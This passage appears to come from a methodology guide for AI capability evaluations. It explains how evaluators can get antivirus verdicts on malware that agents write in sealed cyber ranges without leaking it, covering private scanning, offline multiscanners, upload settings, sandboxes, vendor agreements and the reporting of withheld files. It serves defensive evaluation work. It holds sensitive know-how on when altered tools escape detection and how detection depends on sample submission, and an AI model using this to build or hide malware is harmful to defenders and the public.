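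A lookup reveals almost nothing about a program that an agent has just written, because no service has a report on it, whether it is ransomware or a harmless calculator. ReversingLabs' *Troubleshooting*, a guide to a similar database, treats "unknown" as a normal result for new files and notes that a large number of unknown files may be custom malware. A match would be the most informative result, because if VirusTotal already has a program that an agent wrote in a sealed range, somebody has probably uploaded a copy.

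Unknown files can also disappear from the results. ReversingLabs accepts up to 100 hashes in one bulk lookup and leaves any it doesn't recognise out of the response. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 hashes and gets 40 results, of which 32 are "malicious". A detection rate of 80% would describe only the files the service already knew, most of them probably public tools, and the other 60 would have no verdict. One version of VirusTotal's API returns a response code of 0 for an unknown file, which a carelessly written script could record as zero detections.

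Evaluators need to use the lookup function rather than the upload function. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) explains that VirusTotal first checks an uploaded file's hash and, if it finds no match, forwards the file to its 71 vendors.

An ordinary hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes, so a lookup also fails for a slightly altered public tool. *TLSH* introduced one of several fingerprints that stay similar when files are similar. According to *Trie Correcting TLSH scalability claims for large dataset malware forensics* (2025), the method is free to use and analysts can search VirusTotal with it. Evaluators can also compute and compare the fingerprints of the agent's file and public tools on their own computers. VirusTotal's *File similarity search* describes another method, which uses a file's structure and covers Windows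 programs and several document formats but not plain scripts. All these methods can identify the tool an agent started from, but the verdict on the original may not apply to the altered copy.

### VirusTotal's private service

VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a paid service that keeps files on VirusTotal's infrastructure and doesn't share them with other customers or security vendors. The service usually deletes the file and its report after 24 hours, though customers can change this period. Evaluators therefore need to save the report promptly. By default, everyone in the customer's VirusTotal group who has access to the service can see the file, so evaluators should restrict access to named people.

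The report contains no antivirus verdicts, which are the main reason to use a multiscanner. Keeping the file private probably rules them out, since VirusTotal's exchange with antivirus companies depends on giving them files. Google Threat Intelligence's *Private Scanning* describes the same limit for Google's related service.

The remaining results can still be useful. The service runs the program in several sandboxes, which takes about seven minutes on average, and checks its files, logs and network traffic against detection rules written by the security community. A match shows a company using the same public rule could have detected that behaviour. The service also finds similar files in VirusTotal's public collection, and the engines' verdicts on those files give indirect evidence about a tool the agent altered.

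Customers can choose whether the sandbox has internet access. Evaluators should turn that access off for a program from a cyber range, because the program might attack real systems and couldn't reach its own server anyway.

VirusTotal's *Private Files*, a reference for programmers, lists the antivirus fields as absent from private reports. Software that fills missing fields with zeros would record every private file as undetected. VirusTotal also encourages customers to upload a file publicly if the private scan suggests it is malicious. That advice makes sense for malware found in a real attack, but an evaluator already knows the agent's program is malicious, and no defender is facing it yet.

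### Multiscanners that return antivirus verdicts

An evaluator can get antivirus verdicts privately by running a multiscanner on their own premises. OPSWAT's *Metadefender* advertises a version with more than 35 engines that scans files without sending them outside the customer's network. NATO's product sheet *MetaDefender Core v5.14.2* also lists offline use.

These engines differ from the ones on VirusTotal, which often have cloud access. OPSWAT says its products don't use CrowdStrike's cloud feature because that would send customers' data to CrowdStrike. They also leave out Artemis, a form of cloud detection from Trellix. CrowdStrike may later add a cloud detection to the local database, but OPSWAT can't predict when. If nobody has submitted a program, there may be no cloud detection to add.

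A local multiscanner therefore provides little of the cloud detection the range lacked. But it adds many vendors' local engines, and evaluators can use it on files too dangerous to send anywhere. An offline copy that is not updated after the day of the run also keeps the submission effect and later detection updates out of the results.

Some engines let the customer turn on cloud scanning. OPSWAT lists Sophos, AhnLab and Lionic among them and says cloud scanning can significantly increase detection, but it requires sending data to the vendor. Evaluators need to find out whether an engine sends a hash or the whole file before they turn on cloud scanning.

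OPSWAT also runs a hosted multiscanner, MetaDefender Cloud, whose three modes treat files differently. According to OPSWAT's *Private Scanning and Private Processing with MetaDefender Cloud APIs*, anyone who makes an ordinary upload agrees that OPSWAT may share programs with partners that exchange malware. In the paid private scanning mode, OPSWAT deletes the file after the scan and doesn't share it, but other people can still find the result by the file's hash. With private processing, retrieving the result requires the customer's access key.

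Unlike VirusTotal's private service, this one returns results from multiple antivirus engines. It is a reasonable choice for files that an evaluator is willing to share with one outside company. But OPSWAT generally prefers local detection, so its engines probably miss some of what the same vendors' cloud services would detect.

### One connected product with sample upload off

An evaluator can also install a commercial product on a new virtual machine, connect it to the vendor, turn off sample upload and scan the agent's files. The product can still look up hashes and reputation, and its verdict comes from software that companies use.

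Default upload settings differ between vendors. Microsoft, ESET's *Cloud-based protection* and Elastic describe products that upload some files unless the customer changes a setting, while SonicWall's *CrowdStrike (CS): Exclusions* reports that CrowdStrike leaves uploads off by default.

| Product | Default upload setting | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | Sends "safe" samples, including programs and batch scripts | Two other features can collect files and have their own settings |
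| ESET Endpoint Security | Sends suspicious files, except common document types | Data already waiting to be sent still goes to ESET after the customer turns the system off |
| Elastic Defend | Sends samples of unknown malware | Restricting its cloud services can severely limit protection |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | Sends no files | Unknown programs and programs linked to a detection have separate settings |

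In Microsoft's "Send safe samples automatically" setting, "safe" means that a file is unlikely to contain personal information, and Microsoft gives .exe and .dll files as examples. An evaluator who chose this setting could therefore upload an agent's new malware without meaning to. Microsoft's two other ways of collecting samples are requests made through the Defender portal and automated investigations after an alert. Microsoft treats uploaded samples as customer data and lets the customer choose where and how long to keep them.

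Turning off sample upload also disables Defender's block at first sight, which changes what the evaluator is measuring. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to only send safe samples* (2026) reproduces a US defence configuration rule that requires sample upload. A test with upload off would therefore not represent Defender on a network that follows this rule.

ESET and Elastic both let customers turn off sample uploads but keep reputation lookups. Turning off ESET's whole cloud system also weakens other features, including its ransomware protection. Kaspersky offers a private copy of its reputation databases that customers can consult without sending data to Kaspersky. But these databases can't contain a verdict on a program that nobody outside the range has seen. Kaspersky (2025) also warns that its product may skip the lookup for files it has scanned before, which is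 another reason to use a new machine for each test.

Evaluators can estimate how much detection they lose by keeping upload off if they test new programs that would be harmless to release. They scan the programs on a new machine with upload off, then on another new machine with upload on. Suppose the product flags 10 of 40 programs in the first scan and 16 in the second. Upload and the analysis that follows may account for the 6 extra detections, though some could be due to random variation between scans. The upload-off scan comes first because otherwise the vendor would already have copies of the programs. The result may not hold for more dangerous programs, which could behave very differently.

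The copied files should also keep their original download marks, because gaining or losing one in transit could change which checks the product performs.

Even with upload off, Defender sends the vendor metadata that includes some hashes designed to match similar files. The vendor might use these to recognise related files later, so turning upload off reduces the submission effect but doesn't remove it.

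Before scanning anything dangerous, evaluators can test the upload setting with a large, new and harmless program. Outgoing traffic should rise by roughly the size of the file when upload is on and stay small when it is off. This test works even though the traffic is encrypted, but it can miss uploads that the product delays. Evaluators should also let the machine connect only to the vendor's addresses and delete the machine after the scan, before it can send anything left in a queue.

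### Private sandboxes

CrowdStrike's *Request Falcon* offers a paid sandbox with private submissions and a version that keeps files on the customer's premises. CrowdStrike's free service, Hybrid Analysis, uses the same technology but is public, so evaluators should check which one they are using. CrowdStrike says the paid sandbox's results include a risk summary, a verdict, signs of malicious activity and matches with network detection rules.

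An on-premises sandbox may still communicate with its vendor. Broadcom's *Addressing Secrecy Concerns for On-premise Communications* gives separate commands to turn off transmissions to the company's cloud. Broadcom also argues that thorough analysis requires letting malware try to contact outside systems. Evaluators can meet much of this need with simulated servers without giving the program a real internet connection.

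Evaluators should report sandbox verdicts separately from those of installed products. A sandbox can observe a program for several minutes before classifying it as malicious, but an installed product may have to classify the program before it does any damage.

### Agreements with a vendor

An evaluator could make an agreement with one vendor to get a full cloud verdict without giving the file to the vendor's competitors. Ordinary submission portals offer a limited version of this. Microsoft, for example, immediately scans suspicious files submitted by signed-in users and returns its latest determination. An analyst may examine the files later. The immediate result is closer to what the product would have returned on the day of the run, because the analyst may use time and expertise that the product wouldn't have had during an attack.

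Microsoft's submission form also lets users ask for a file to be removed on a date they choose. If several people submit the same file, Microsoft keeps it until all their retention periods have ended.

For files from a range, a negotiated agreement should cover at least these points:

- which staff and systems may handle the file, and when the vendor must delete it;
- whether the vendor may share it with other companies;
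- whether the vendor may add detections for it immediately or must wait until the test ends;
- which product settings the test uses, and whether the results include the time and type of each detection;
- whether the evaluator may publish the results and name the vendor.

Delaying new detections would protect later scans from the submission effect, but a vendor might refuse if the file resembled malware already in use. The vendor also has an interest in its product doing well, so evaluators can make the test fairer by mixing in matched harmless programs and not revealing which files came from the agent. An automatic scan is better evidence than a list of detections that the vendor's analysts prepared after seeing the files.

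### Choosing a route for each file

The right route depends on whether the code is new and whether it would work outside the range. No published rule for AI evaluations appears to assign responsibility for approving submissions, so the approvers in this table are a proposal.

| File | Defensible route | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified public tool | Hash lookup, then a new scan of the service's existing copy | The person running the scan |
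| Lightly altered public tool | Local multiscanner and similarity search, with public upload only if the change is trivial | A second evaluator who has read the change |
| New code that works only in the range | Local multiscanner, then a private service or a connected product with upload off | A security specialist and the range's owner |
| New code that would work elsewhere | Local multiscanner and offline sandbox, then perhaps one vendor under an agreement | A senior person outside the evaluation team |

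To confirm that a tool is unmodified, the evaluator should compare its hash with that of the official release. If the hashes differ, the file belongs in another row of the table, even if its name and behaviour look familiar. For an unmodified tool, the evaluator should report the verdict and its date, and state that the vendor already knew the malware.

A small change to a public tool can make it unsafe to release. Suppose 30 local engines flag the original. If 28 flag the altered copy, an attacker would gain little from it, and a public upload is probably acceptable after a check for private information. If only two flag the copy, the change may have made the tool much harder to detect, and the file should stay private even though most of its code is public. Evaluators should report the original's verdict separately and never substitute it for a missing verdict on the copy.

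If code works only in the range, the specialist should check it for reusable methods, and the range's owner should check it for private details. If neither finds a problem, a leak from a private service would do little harm. If the specialist isn't sure, the evaluator should treat the code as if it would work elsewhere.

If the code would work outside the range, someone independent of the evaluation team should approve the scan, because the team benefits from getting more verdicts. The approver should consult the model's developer if the model is unreleased. If the code exploits a previously unknown flaw, the maker of the affected software should hear about the flaw before any security vendor receives the code. A connected security product with uploads turned off is a poor choice for such code, because one wrong setting could release the file.

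If the approver refuses, the evaluator can still keep the file for a later decision. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) describes suitable precautions. Its researchers kept malware samples in encrypted storage with restricted access, recorded who used them, analysed them only in isolated virtual machines, and never moved them to general-purpose computers.

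### Reporting files that nobody submitted

A file that nobody submitted has no verdict, so it should count neither as detected nor as missed. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses* separates "undetected" from results where an engine couldn't examine the file, and shows whether the analysis is still running. Evaluators can start with these categories, add "withheld as too dangerous" and "no record found", and note how they obtained each verdict.

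Mistakes here may be hard to notice because zero detections are a plausible result for new programs, as Saha and Shukla's tests showed. A table of zeros could look like a real finding even if nobody had scanned the files.

Withheld files can also distort a comparison between models. In this invented example, each model leaves 40 files, and an engine flags half the files it receives.

| | Model A | Model B |
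|---|---|---|
| Files withheld | 4 | 20 |
| Files scanned | 36 | 20 |
| Files flagged | 18 | 10 |
| Rate if withheld files count as missed | 18/40 = 45% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Possible rate for all 40 files | 45% to 55% | 25% to 75% |

Counting withheld files as missed makes Model B's programs look much harder to detect, when the main difference is that the evaluators considered more of them dangerous. Leaving the withheld files out makes the models look equal at 50%, but this could also be wrong, because the withheld files are probably the newest and most capable programs, and engines may detect those less often.

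A local scan can narrow the range without releasing any files. Suppose an offline copy of the same vendor's product flags 8 of Model B's 20 withheld files. If the connected product would also have flagged those 8, the lower limit rises from 25% to 45% (18/40). The upper limit stays at 75%, because the connected product might have flagged the other 12. It might not have flagged all 8 if the vendor's cloud sometimes overrules local detections, so evaluators should test for this on files they can safely scan both ways.
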